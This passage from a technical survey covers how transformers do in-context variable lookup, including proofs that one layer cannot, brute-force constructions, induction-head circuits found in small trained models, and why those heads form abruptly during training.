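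The prompts for INDEX repeat the token 0 many times. Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, adapt the proof to prompts where every variable occurs in only one binding. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, they find that heads × width × precision must be at least $\tfrac13N\log N$. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses INDEX for prompts that list the edges of a graph, where the model must follow the only edge leaving a given point. The size of a one-layer model must grow with the number of edges $M$, even though a graph with $M$ edges needs only about $3\sqrt M$ points.

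### Why the two results are compatible

The four-prompt proof appears to rule out one-layer lookup at any size, while the INDEX proof leaves room for large models. They make different assumptions about what happens after attention:

| Proof | Attention | After attention | Models ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zou | any number of ReLU heads, or one softmax head | linear readout | all widths and precisions |
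| Rajaraman and colleagues | two softmax heads, on the eight prompts | linear readout | all widths and precisions |
| Sanford and colleagues | any number of softmax heads | any function | those too small for the prompt length |

In the INDEX proof, Bob can compute anything from the heads' outputs, so the bound holds for feed-forward layers of any size. With no limit on those layers, a brute-force solution is possible if the attention layer is wide enough. Hampe and colleagues construct one with a single softmax head and width $2N+2$. The head copies the whole prompt into the last position, and feed-forward layers do the lookup there.

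Take "A 1 B 2 A" and number the tokens A, B, 1 and 2 from 1 to 4. The attention score of each token is the logarithm of its number, so after exponentiation its weight is proportional to the number itself. Each position also writes to its own coordinate. The head's output is then

$$\left(\tfrac1{11},\tfrac3{11},\tfrac2{11},\tfrac4{11},\tfrac1{11}\right),$$

which lists the prompt in order, up to a common factor. The residual stream still contains the last token, and that fixes the factor. The size of this solution grows as $N\log N$, the same rate as the lower bound. The head never searches for A, and all the matching takes place in the feed-forward layers.

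### Layers that receive the previous token for free

The INDEX proof fails if each position already contains its neighbour's token. A single position then holds input from both Alice and Bob before attention starts, as it does after the first layer of a two-layer model. Hampe and colleagues prove that one layer is enough when each position holds a variable and its value. Their construction uses one head with hard attention, a width of 4 and a precision that grows with $\log N$.

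They place all $N$ tokens around a circle and represent each by the cosine and sine of its angle. A token's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with any other token is smaller. With 1,000 tokens, neighbours are so close that the attention scores of a match and a near-miss differ by only 0.000010, and a softmax would need an enormous scaling factor to separate them. Adding a second pair of coordinates, whose angles run around the circle 88 times as fast, raises the difference to 0.007698.

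Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, build access to the previous token into attention itself. They change each key vector to

$$k_j'=k_j+\gamma(k_j-k_{j-1})=(1+\gamma)k_j-\gamma k_{j-1},$$

and in the main version they change the query vectors in the same way. The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the previous position counts.

An example that changes only the key vectors and omits positional encoding shows why one layer is now enough. If $\gamma=1$ and the weights give a score of −1 for a match between two tokens and 0 otherwise, then in "A 1 B 2 A" the last A gives both As a score of −2, because it matches them directly. The "1" gets +1, because the token before it matches and the minus sign in $k_j'$ reverses the sign of the −1. B and 2 get 0. With a scaling factor of 5, the "1" receives about 99% of the attention.

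Maitra and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the INDEX bound intact and drops only one of its premises, that a key vector depends on one token. In effect, the architecture contains a fixed previous-token head, which looks back exactly one position. That doesn't help with "A=1 B=2 A=", where the token before each value is an equals sign.

They also give their own argument for why ordinary attention fails. If a key vector reflects only its own token and the other tokens are random, a head can't single out the token that follows A. In a prompt of length $T$, the probability that its attention peaks at that token is at most $1/(T-2)$, whatever the width. This bound restricts where one head's attention peaks, but the layer can still answer correctly, since the brute-force solution above gets every answer right without its attention having to peak at the value.

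In the experiments, changing only the key vectors worked better (0.949 accuracy) than changing both keys and queries (0.811). Changing only the queries gave 0.033, below the chance level of 0.071. These are the best results over a range of $\gamma$ values, so they somewhat overstate performance. On another version of the task, with random offsets, the unmodified model reached 0.99 within 500 training steps and the best $\gamma$ was zero.

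### Longer matches and longer chains

Sometimes one token isn't enough to identify the right place, and the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last several tokens. This doesn't require more layers if the first layer has enough heads. One head can copy the token one position back, another the token two positions back, and so on, and the matching head compares all the copies at once. With only one head per layer it's harder, because that head has to merge several tokens into one weighted sum without losing their order. The best construction in 2024 needed three layers, and a 2025 proof reduced that to two.

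Chains of assignments do seem to need more depth, but much less than one copy-and-match circuit per hop. Take the prompt "d=3 c=d b=c a=b a=", where the answer is four hops away:

1. The first layer copies each variable to the position of its value, which gives four records: d→3, c→d, b→c and a→b.
2. In the second layer, each record looks up the record it points to. The record for a now leads to c, and the record for c leads to 3.
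3. In the third layer, the record for a looks up the record for c and gets 3.
4. In the fourth layer, the last position looks up a and reads out 3.

Each extra layer doubles the distance a record can cover, so five layers are enough for eight hops, and the depth grows with $\log k$ for $k$ hops. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) proves the same growth for a variant of attention that uses less compute and searches for approximate nearest neighbours.

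It is not known for certain whether standard transformers could manage with even less depth. In a separate 2024 paper, Sanford and colleagues proved that small transformers need a number of layers proportional to $\log k$, assuming the 1-vs-2 cycle conjecture. The conjecture concerns many computers that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds. It states that they need a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$ to tell one cycle of $n$ points from two cycles of $n/2$ points. Nobody has proved the conjecture, so the lower bound on depth is also conditional.

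Rajaraman and colleagues have a single-layer result without such an assumption. They encode parity as a chain and conclude that a layer with $k$ softmax heads and a linear readout can't follow $k+1$ hops, whatever its width.

Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved an unconditional bound for several layers. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a transformer with $L$ layers needs a width that grows polynomially with prompt length to apply $L$ functions in sequence. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) explains the method, which extends the game between Alice and Bob to $L+2$ players. Each layer becomes a round of messages, and the number of heads, the width and the precision limit the length of the messages.

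This is consistent with following $k$ hops in about $\log k$ layers because the tasks differ. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out that Chen, Peng and Wu's functions take a second argument at every step. That argument differs from step to step and affects the result, which presumably blocks the shortcut of working out two steps in advance. For plain $k$-hop lookup, an unconditional bound for several layers still appeared to be open in 2025.

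### Patterns as variables

Chen and Zou also study a harder version of lookup, in which the variable is a pattern. In "aab=1 abb=2 ccd=", the model should answer "1" because "ccd" and "aab" share no letters but have the same pattern, two identical letters followed by a different one.

The same kind of cancellation shows that one layer can't even recognise such patterns on their own. Suppose one list contains "aa", "bb" and "cc" twice each, and another contains "ab", "ac", "ba", "bc", "ca" and "cb" once each. In both lists, every letter appears twice in first place and twice in second place. The outputs of a one-layer ReLU model therefore have the same total for both lists, so it can't give one label to all the repeated pairs and another to all the mixed ones.

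Three layers are enough for lookup with patterns. In the first layer, each letter attends to its occurrences within its own block and collects their positions. In "aab", both a's collect positions 1 and 2, and b collects position 3. "ccd" gives the same result, so the output depends on the pattern and not on the specific letters. The second layer combines each pattern with its value and begins comparing it with the queried pattern, and the third completes the match and reads out the value. For patterns of length $l$, the construction uses $2l$ heads.

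Chen and Zou's evidence that two layers fail is experimental, which is weaker than a proof. They trained models on patterns of length five. Models with one or two layers performed like random guessing, while those with three solved the task and those with four learned it faster. As in their lookup experiments, the first layer started from the pattern in their construction, so a two-layer solution that works differently could still exist.

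### Size bounds and trained models

The INDEX bound is too loose to explain why a large language model would use two layers for lookup. GPT-2 small's context holds at most 1,024 tokens, enough for an INDEX problem with 511 bits. Each layer has 12 heads that output 64 numbers each, which at 16 bits per number makes 12,288 bits, far more than Alice needs. Maitra and colleagues suggest that the bound could matter for models with fewer than 100 million parameters, but by this count it would matter only if a layer were tiny or the prompt very long.

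The bound also applies only to models that answer every prompt correctly, so a smaller one-layer model could still answer many correctly. Sanford and colleagues mention an average-case bound by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, but it covers a task closer to two hops.

Hampe and colleagues trained small one-layer models with one head and a feed-forward layer. With 100 bindings and 1,000 possible tokens, models of width 16 and 32 got over 99% of answers right when each position held both a variable and its value. When variables and values were at separate positions, accuracy stayed below 0.6%. An INDEX argument rules out perfect accuracy here only for the narrowest models. The 100 values in a prompt hold about 1,000 bits, and a head of width 4 with 32-bit numbers can pass on only 128 bits.

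It can't explain what happened with 10 bindings and 20 tokens. There the values contain only about 43 bits, which even a head of width 4 can store, yet accuracy ranged from 13.64% to 21.71%. The brute-force solution needs a width of 22. The models of width 32 were wide enough, but their feed-forward layers were probably too small for that solution. A model that ignored the variable and always answered with the most frequent value in the prompt would be right about 21.8% of the time, so even the best of these models may not have learned to look anything up.

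## What is found inside small models trained on lookup tasks

Chen and Zou also trained attention-only models on prompts like "A=1 B=2 A=", with the same one-hot tokens and positions as in their construction. They used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on a random batch of examples. Only the prediction at the final "=" counted towards the error.

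One-layer models never did better than guessing, but two-layer models learned the task after enough training steps, and extra heads made no significant difference. Because the first layer of the two-layer models was preset to do the copying, training only had to find the matching step, so the experiment can't show that training discovers copying.

The head start also makes the comparison between one-layer and two-layer models harder to interpret. In the preset pattern, the last "=" attends only to the A before it, so a one-layer model begins with no information about any value where it has to answer. The proof allows a one-layer model to get up to three of every four prompts right, so its failure to beat guessing may be partly due to the preset pattern.

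### Reading the attention maps

Chen and Zou show attention maps of a trained two-layer model for "A=1B=2A=" and for a second prompt that asks about B. In the first prompt they point to three cells:

| Layer | Information moves from | to | Chen and Zou's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "1" | fourth position | copying the value |
| 1 | the second "A" | last position | copying the variable to look up |
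| 2 | the position that now holds "1" | last position | matching on A and reading out "1" |

The second row fits the construction, since the final "=" position must contain information about which variable to look up. The first row is puzzling because the fourth token of the prompt is B, so the value 1 would move into the wrong binding, where nothing marks it as A's. The second prompt has the same problem, since "2" moves to the first position, which holds A.

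Both descriptions make sense if the model saw the bindings in the opposite order, as "B=2A=1A=" and "B=2A=1B=". Then 1 moves to the A of its own binding, and 2 moves to the B of its own binding. Such a mix-up seems plausible because the caption also mistakenly prints the same prompt for both examples.

On that reading, both first-layer cells are among the 14 (out of 64) that Chen and Zou set to 1 before training, so their high values could be left over from the start. But Chen and Zou describe the two cells as relatively high, which suggests that training weakened at least some of the others and kept the copies the answer needs.

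The evidence for both steps comes only from attention maps, because Chen and Zou did not ablate or patch anything. At most, the maps show that a model can keep a copying pattern it already has while learning to match.

### Merging neighbouring tokens in regression tasks

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained a two-layer attention-only model without building in a copying pattern. Each prompt alternates between inputs and outputs ($x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$) and ends with a new input, whose output the model must predict. Every output is $Wx$, where the matrix $W$ changes from prompt to prompt. The task resembles lookup, with inputs as variables and outputs as values, except that the new input usually doesn't match any earlier one exactly.

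One way to solve the task is to fit $W$ to the examples by gradient descent. Starting from $W=0$, a single step of size $\eta$ on the average squared error over $N$ examples gives

$$W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,x_i^\top,\qquad \hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{new}}).$$

The formula on the right describes a matching head without a softmax. The new input supplies the query, each $x_i$ is a key and each $y_i$ is a value. Suppose the examples are $(1,0)\to 3$ and $(0,1)\to 5$, and $\eta=N=2$. For the new input $(1,0)$, the head returns 3, which is plain lookup. For $(0.5,0.5)$, it returns 4, halfway between 3 and 5.

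A head can compute this sum only if $x_i$ and $y_i$ are at the same position. In most of their experiments, von Oswald and colleagues put both into one token, and a single attention layer was enough. When $x_i$ and $y_i$ are in alternating tokens, the first layer has to combine each pair at one position.

To test whether the first layer of a two-layer model copies each example's output to the position of its input, researchers measured how much the layer's activations at each position would change if each input token changed slightly. The activations at an input's position became sensitive to the next token, which holds the matching output, and stayed insensitive to all the others. The model's error dropped only after this happened. Although the model had two layers, its error fell to the level of one gradient step, which makes sense if the first layer did the copying and the second did the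 matching. Training took about ten times as long as with ready-made pairs, and its speed varied a lot between random starts.

Von Oswald and colleagues couldn't train a first layer without a softmax to make the copy. They prove that weights that make the copy exist for such a layer, so the obstacle must lie in the training.

Sensitivity is better evidence of copying than an attention map because it reflects the value vectors as well as the attention weights. But von Oswald and colleagues never disrupted the copy to see whether the prediction got worse, and they inferred the second layer's role from the size of the error. They call these findings preliminary.

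A follow-up found the same first-layer step in deeper models. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained models with seven softmax attention layers, feed-forward layers and a causal mask to predict the next observation in a sequence. In the simplest version, each observation follows from the previous one by a linear rule, which the model has to infer from the sequence. They then fitted linear probes, which are linear functions that estimate a quantity from a model's activations.

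A probe could recover the observation at position 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output at position 50, but the error rose quickly for earlier positions. When each observation revealed only part of the underlying state, probes could also recover positions 48, 47 and 46. The task requires these earlier observations because a single partial observation doesn't determine the next one, but several together can. Probes show only that the information is present, and later layers might not use it.

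### A matching head that skips a common token

In ordinary text, the token after a variable isn't always its value. Chen and colleagues built a task around this problem. Their sequences are drawn from 65 characters, which follow each other about as often as they do in Shakespeare, plus a noise token. One character is the trigger. Each sequence has its own correct token, and every time the trigger appears, the next token is either the correct one or the noise token, with equal probability. The sequence ends with the trigger after 256 tokens.

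The trigger is the variable and the correct token is its value. For example, the model might see "… q m … q # … q m … q", where q is the trigger, m is the correct token and # is the noise token. The correct token changes from sequence to sequence, but the noise token is always #.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with feed-forward layers on this task. The full model predicted the noise token about half the time, as it should given the training data. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the correct token with a probability of about 0.98. This is causal evidence that the layer supplies the noise token and that the rest of the model can find the value without it. But the experiment doesn't separate copying from matching, because both heads stayed in place.

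In attention maps, the matching head attends to the correct tokens that follow the trigger and largely ignores the noise tokens that do. A pure induction head would give both the same score, since both come right after the trigger. Chen and colleagues also trained a model first without noise, and its matching head attended to every token that came right after a trigger. When they continued training on noisy sequences, the attention shifted to the correct tokens.

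The head can tell the two apart because its key vectors reflect each position's own token as well as the copied one. In the simplified one-layer version that Chen and colleagues analyse, the score between the final trigger $q$ and a position holding token $j$, with token $i$ before it, is

$$e_q^\top W_{QK}\,(\tilde e_i+e_j)=e_q^\top W_{QK}\,\tilde e_i+e_q^\top W_{QK}\,e_j.$$

The first term can raise the score of positions that come after a trigger, and the second can lower it if the token there is noise. A single gradient step provably moves the weights toward both effects, provided the feed-forward layer has already learned to predict the noise and training data is unlimited. The resulting differences in score are tiny, at least of order $1/N^3$ for the first effect and $1/N^4$ for the second, where $N$ is the number of ordinary tokens, so the theorem explains which way the attention moves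 but not how far it eventually goes.

The feed-forward layer learns to predict the noise token before the attention layer does because the task is easier for it. The noise token follows the trigger in every sequence, so a feed-forward layer can learn the pair from the last token alone. According to another of the paper's theorems, this takes a number of training sequences that hardly grows with the vocabulary size $N$, whereas the attention layer's value matrix needs a number proportional to $N$ to learn the same association reliably. Once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise token, attending to that token does little to improve the model's predictions.

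In a model without feed-forward layers, the value matrix has to store both the noise and the lookup. Chen and colleagues found the noise in a small part of the matrix that is a single outer product. If the noise is rare enough, the model predicts the correct token once that part is removed. They prove this for a simplified memory with two ordinary tokens and a noise rate between 0.2 and 0.4.

### Cutting connections between the two heads

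Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*) tested both steps causally in a model trained from random weights. The model has a 64-dimensional residual stream and two layers, each with one softmax attention head and one feed-forward layer.

Their sequences are up to 256 tokens long and use ten possible tokens, called states. A Markov chain generates each sequence, which means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A 10×10 table lists these probabilities, and every chain has a different table. If the model has never seen a chain before, the best it can do is count. Suppose the current state has already occurred $n$ times with a successor, and state $\tau$ came next in $m$ of those cases. The best estimate of the probability that $\tau$ comes next is

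$$\frac{m+1}{n+10}.$$

If there are 20 earlier occurrences and state 7 followed 8 of them, the estimate for state 7 is 9/30, or 0.3. This is lookup of a variable with many values, and the answer reflects how often each value occurred.

A model trained on 1,024 different chains came close to this rule, including on new chains. Gibson and colleagues first averaged the model's attention over 2,048 sequences. The first head attended mostly to the previous state, and the second attended to positions right after earlier occurrences of the current state. This is the same kind of evidence as Chen and Zou's, which came from only two prompts.

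Gibson and colleagues then cut individual connections by replacing what passed along each one with its average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, they could alter one part of what a later component reads and leave the rest alone. The model has 23 such connections, counting the query and key vectors of each head separately. They kept the connections whose normalised effect exceeded 0.25.

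To check the result, they cut all the other connections at once. After they had removed one unnecessary connection and added a useful one, the remaining circuit preserved much of the model's behaviour. Removing any further connection made the predictions worse, and adding any other brought little improvement. The circuit works as follows:

1. The first head copies the previous state to each position.
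2. The first feed-forward layer combines the copied state with the position's own state.
3. The second head builds its query, key and value vectors from the results. It attends to positions where the copied state equals the current one.
4. The second feed-forward layer turns what the head has collected into predictions, with some of the head's output also going directly to the final readout.

In the hand-built circuit, the matching head reads the copied token and the current token directly, with no feed-forward layer in between. In the trained model, these direct connections fell below the threshold. An experimenter who cut only the direct path from the copying head to the matching head could therefore wrongly conclude that the matching head doesn't depend on the copying head.

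Gibson and colleagues don't think the detour through the feed-forward layer is essential. They suggest that the layer may clean up the combined information before the matching head uses it. They also trained a model without feed-forward layers, in which the second head could compare either the current or the copied state on the query side with either one on the key side. The weights for all four comparisons started at zero, and only the weight for comparing the query's current state with the key's copied state grew. However, the architecture made this easier to learn by keeping the copied state in a separate slot.

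The cuts show that the full model's predictions depend on the first head's output and on the matching head's use of it. The conclusion that the first head specifically copies the previous state comes from its attention. Gibson and colleagues also trained a one-layer version with a feed-forward layer, and it never learned to use pairs of neighbouring states. This supports Chen and Zou's finding about depth without relying on preset weights.

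### Copying without matching

A previous-token head isn't always part of a copy-and-match circuit. When Gibson and colleagues trained the same architecture on fewer than about 94 chains, it memorised their tables instead of learning to count. The first head still copied the previous state, but the second no longer looked for matches. It spread its attention widely and averaged over the whole sequence:

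$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the state at position $i$, and $\lambda$ is the vector that the first feed-forward layer produces for a pair of neighbouring states. The average $\varphi_n$ indicates which of the memorised chains produced the sequence. The second feed-forward layer combines $\varphi_n$ with the current state and retrieves the probabilities stored in its weights.

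The first feed-forward layer matters more here than in the matching circuit. If $\lambda$ were a vector for the first state plus a vector for the second, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs. The sequences "ABABABAB" and "AABBAABB" would have nearly the same average, even though A is always followed by B in the first and only half the time in the second. The layer therefore has to represent each pair as something other than a sum of separate contributions from its two states.

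Activation patching confirmed the role of the average. Gibson and colleagues took the second head's output from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model processed a sequence from another chain. The model then predicted the next state according to the first chain's table. This output identifies the chain, and the model applies that chain's table to whatever the current state is. A matching head's output would instead carry information about what followed the current state.

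The circuit was easiest to isolate in a model trained on 32 chains. In models trained on 64 or 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues had to restore many more connections to recover performance, although patching still had the same effect.

Memorising has an advantage when there are few chains. An ideal memoriser that uses pairs needs only around 100 states to identify one of 128 chains, whereas counting needs around 10,000 to become about as accurate. But a memoriser fails on new chains, so testing a model on bindings it hasn't seen can show whether it has memorised.

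Even success on new chains doesn't prove that a model has a matching head. Gibson and colleagues forced the second head to attend equally to all positions, which makes matching impossible. Models with a residual stream about 100 numbers wide still learned to predict new chains when trained on enough of them. There are 10 × 10 possible pairs of states, so 100 numbers are enough to hold the frequency of each pair. The second feed-forward layer can then pick out the frequencies of the pairs that begin with the current state.

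This resembles the brute-force one-layer solution by Hampe and colleagues. It would be an inefficient way to solve Chen and Zou's task, because the residual stream would have to be 10,000 numbers wide, one for each possible pair of the 100 variables and 100 values.

### Where the variable and its value come together

The place where a model stores a binding depends largely on whether its tokens can read later ones:

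| Model | Can read later tokens | Where the pair comes together |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zou, before training | yes | every position of the binding |
| Chen and Zou, after training | yes | the variable's position, if the bindings were in the opposite order |
| Von Oswald and colleagues, regression | yes | the input's position |
| Gibson and colleagues, matching circuit | no | the position of the second state in each pair |
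| Gibson and colleagues, uniform second head | no | the last position, after averaging over all pairs |

The models in the second and third rows copy the value backwards to its variable's position. A causal mask prevents this, so these models are a poor guide to where a language model stores its bindings. The matching circuit of Gibson and colleagues copies a state forward to the position of the next state. In "A 1 B 2 A", this corresponds to the value's position, which is the first place to look in a causal model.

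If the model stores each variable-value pair at the value's position, the matching head can find the variable and collect its value in the same place, and it has to do this only for the variable being looked up. If the model instead gathers every pair at the last position, that position has to hold all the bindings at once, including those that aren't needed.

None of the causal experiments covers the full circuit for "A=1 B=2 A=". In the tasks used by Gibson and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, the last token is the variable to look up, so their models need only one kind of copy, from each token to the next. The format with equals signs needs two. Among the trained models here, only Chen and Zou's makes both kinds, and Chen and Zou built both into its first layer before training.

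## When and why the two heads form during training

The matching head depends on information copied by an earlier head, and copying that information is useful only if later layers use it. Either head alone therefore does little to lower the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. On lookup tasks, the loss tends to stay almost flat for a long time and then drop steeply, and both heads appear during the drop. Language models show a similar drop early in training.

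A model on the plateau has already learned part of the task. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only models on prompts that showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the images. Random guessing among the five possible labels would be right 20% of the time. On the plateau the model was right 50% of the time, because it had learned to answer with one of the two labels in the prompt, but not which one. After the loss dropped, accuracy reached 99.99%. Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, saw a similar progression with Markov chains. Their models began with uniform predictions, then used how often each state had occurred in the sequence, and then switched rapidly to counting pairs of states.

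Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a toy model made of three vectors, and single numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose three parts of a circuit have strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-abc)^2.$$

Gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate $bc(1-abc)$, so $a$ hardly changes while $b$ and $c$ are small. If all three start at 0.1, the loss takes 8.1 units of time to fall from 0.50 to 0.38. It then takes another 1.4 units to reach 0.04. If $b$ and $c$ are fixed at 1 from the start, the loss reaches 0.04 after 1.2 units, without a plateau.

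### From the readout back to the copy

In 2023, Bietti and colleagues studied the order in which a model learns its weight matrices. They used Shakespeare-like sequences like those of Chen and colleagues, but without a noise token and with one or more triggers. When every sequence had the same triggers, a two-layer transformer predicted the correct tokens after their first occurrence with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 55% for one layer, and its matching head responded only to those triggers. When the triggers varied, accuracy was 95% and the head responded to any repeated character. So a model can learn a lookup that works for only a handful of variables.

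To follow the learning process, they used a simplified model with many of its weights frozen at random values. It learned the ordinary character frequencies first, then the matching head's output matrix, and only then where the heads should attend. The gradient helps to explain why. For a matrix $W$ that maps an input token $z$ directly to a prediction, a gradient step adds a multiple of

$$\sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p(k\mid z)-\hat p(k\mid z))\,u_k\,e_z^\top\big],$$

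where $p$ is the true probability that $k$ comes next, $\hat p$ is the model's estimate, and $u_k$ and $e_z$ are the output and input vectors. An untrained model gives each of the 65 characters a probability of about 0.015. If $k$ follows $z$ half the time, the very first step therefore stores "after $z$, predict $k$" with a coefficient of 0.485 times the frequency of $z$. The output matrix also gets a usable signal early on, because an untrained head returns an average of the whole prompt, and the right answer is somewhere in that average. Moving the attention around does little good until the output matrix can turn what the head finds into a prediction.

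Also in 2023, Gautam Reddy reduced the circuit to three numbers that set the attention scores directly, and this simplified model reproduced the abrupt learning of an in-context classification task. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the numbers correspond to attending to the previous token, matching, and reading out the answer. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* that Reddy's model learned lookup under the same training-data conditions that favour it in transformers: many rare items, items that recur in bursts, and variation within each class. But Reddy chose the three numbers to imitate the circuit, so the model does not explain why gradient descent would find them.

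*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) derives this for prompts with $N$ pairs of items and labels. In a simplified two-layer model whose weights start at zero, training can only ever move the weights in 19 directions, however large the model is. Three of the 19 make up the circuit, and in experiments the model learned slightly faster when the other 16 were switched off. With only these three left, the readout always forms first, then the matching, and the copying last:

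- **Readout.** The untrained matching head averages over all $2N+1$ tokens, including the right label. Passing this average on to the output is slightly better than outputting nothing. With 16 pairs of orthonormal vectors, it can lower the squared error from 1 to 0.97 at best. The gradient towards it shrinks as $1/N$.
- **Matching.** The untrained copying head also computes averages. Because of the causal mask, an item takes up a larger share of the average at its own label than at any later label. The matching head can use this trace of a copy, but the trace is of size $1/N$, and so is the attention weight it acts on, which makes the gradient proportional to $1/N^2$.
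- **Copying.** With the other two parts in place, a better copy pays off at once, and the copying head forms quickly.

The readout therefore takes training time proportional to $N$ to form, and the whole circuit takes time proportional to $N^2$. Going from 16 to 32 pairs roughly quadruples the training time for the whole circuit. The proof assumes that the prompt always asks about the last pair, although random position vectors prevent the model from using that regularity.

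The result also qualifies the idea that each head needs the other before it can start to form. The matching head starts to form by using the faint copy that an untrained first layer makes by chance.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Watching the parts grow can't show which of them holds up the rest. Singh and colleagues tested this by replacing chosen activations with those of a finished circuit throughout training, so that the model had to learn only what was left. They call this clamping. They applied it to a model with a single active head in the second layer:

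| Supplied from the start | What the loss does |
|---|---|
| nothing | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| the copying head's attention pattern | much the same |
| the copying head's attention and output | drop over about 75,000 steps |
| the readout | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| the copying head and the readout | nearly smooth decline |
| the copying head and the matching | smooth decline |

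A perfect previous-token attention pattern barely helps without a copy that the matching head can read. The table shows that supplying the readout also shortens the plateau, so the readout contributes to the delay too. Earlier explanations focused on copying and matching and treated the readout as easy.

More image classes made only the matching harder to learn, and more labels made only the readout harder to learn. Both delayed the drop in the full model's loss, so the timing of the drop alone wouldn't have shown which part was affected.

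All eight heads in the full model's second layer came to behave like induction heads to some degree. The strongest was about 98% accurate on its own, yet removing it lowered the model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Any one head could learn the task if the others were switched off throughout training, but it took longer. The redundancy therefore seems to speed up learning even though the finished model doesn't need it.

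### A copying head by itself

In these accounts the jump comes from parts that depend on each other. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, also found a jump in a model that has only the copying head. The model is a single attention layer with no causal mask that must output the previous token at every position. The tokens are independent and equally likely.

Their theory is Bayesian. It doesn't follow training step by step but calculates which attention pattern is most probable after the model has seen $P$ training sequences, given a prior that favours small weights. The symmetry of the task suggests looking at mixtures of uniform attention and perfect copying. For softmax attention over $L$ tokens, a single number $m$ describes the mixture. The preceding token gets the weight $m+(1-m)/L$ and every other token gets $(1-m)/L$. To produce these weights,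 the head's score for the preceding token must exceed the others by

$$\ln\frac{1+(L-1)m}{1-m}.$$

The prior penalises the square of this gap. With 25 tokens, putting 90% of the weight on the preceding token requires a gap of about 5.4. The training data favour copying, and this effect grows with $P$. For intermediate amounts of data, both near-uniform attention and copying are local optima. Once $P$ passes a threshold, copying becomes the better optimum, and the most probable pattern jumps directly from near-uniform attention to copying. The threshold grows roughly as $L\ln^2L$.

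For linear attention, which omits the softmax, the theory instead predicts that the head first starts to attend evenly to all tokens and then shifts smoothly towards copying as the data increase. Networks trained with the standard optimiser Adam closely matched both predictions, as did networks sampled with a noisy form of gradient descent that approximates the Bayesian calculation. In one setting, the softmax model's loss dropped abruptly at around 300 training sequences.

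So a softmax head can switch abruptly even when it doesn't depend on another head. But this switch happens as the amount of training data increases, whereas the plateau in Singh and colleagues' models happens over training time. Lavie and colleagues infer that copying in softmax models appears without warning. That follows for their model, which learns from examples of copying. In a language model, however, training doesn't reward copying until a later layer uses the copy. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer model with a causal mask as the next step.

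### Competition with memorised answers and between circuits

A model may find it easier to lower its loss by memorising common word pairs than by looking values up in the prompt. In computer science texts, "Turing" usually follows "Alan", so a model can store the pair in its weights and ignore the prompt. This fails when the text is about the mathematician Alan Baker. Musat and colleagues work out how much such memorised pairs slow the circuit's formation.

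The 19-directions result generalises to a wide class of tasks whose prompts are lists of short blocks of tokens, including lookup and chains of several hops. If the weights start out as a combination of certain elementary operations, such as "attend one position back" or "match the token that head 1 retrieved", gradient descent keeps them in that form. A two-layer model with one head per layer has 28 such operations, and training mostly uses four. Three of them make up the copy-and-match circuit, and the fourth outputs a token's memorised partner.

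The fourth is the easiest to learn and comes first. After that, prompts that it answers correctly no longer push the model towards lookup. Let $f_r$ be the share of rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and $f_v$ the share of common tokens whose usual partner is wrong in the current prompt. Memorisation then multiplies the gradient for the circuit by

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v.$$

With 10% rare tokens and 20% exceptions, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Without exceptions it would be 0.1. If the relevant binding occurs $b$ times in a long prompt, the gradient is about $b$ times as large. These two theorems give a reason for the effects of rare items and bursts that Reddy's model had reproduced.

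In experiments, a model stripped down to the three circuit operations could look up but not recall, while one stripped down to the fourth operation could recall but not look up. A model restricted to the four operations throughout training learned at nearly the same pace as an unrestricted one. The theory assumes orthonormal embeddings, interchangeable tokens, fixed value matrices and gradients averaged over all possible prompts. Under these assumptions, Musat and colleagues prove that weights of this form keep that form during training. They do not prove that a model with random initial weights will reach it, and they show only by experiment that training moves towards it.

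A model with three layers and one head per layer can form the circuit in three ways. The copying head can be in layer 1 with the matching head in layer 2 or 3, or the copying head can be in layer 2 with the matching head in layer 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and recorded which circuit formed. The boundaries between outcomes were sharp when one of the outcomes was the circuit in layers 2 and 3. That circuit uses layer 2 for copying, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 uses it for matching. The other two circuits share a copying head in layer 1, and the boundary between them was blurred.

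Large initial weights in a circuit didn't reliably make it the one that formed. To form, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 also needed a large initial weight in the competing circuit in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that this competing circuit suppresses the third circuit, which would otherwise have formed instead. So even with three heads, it is hard to predict from the initial weights where the circuit will form.

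### Matching by similarity

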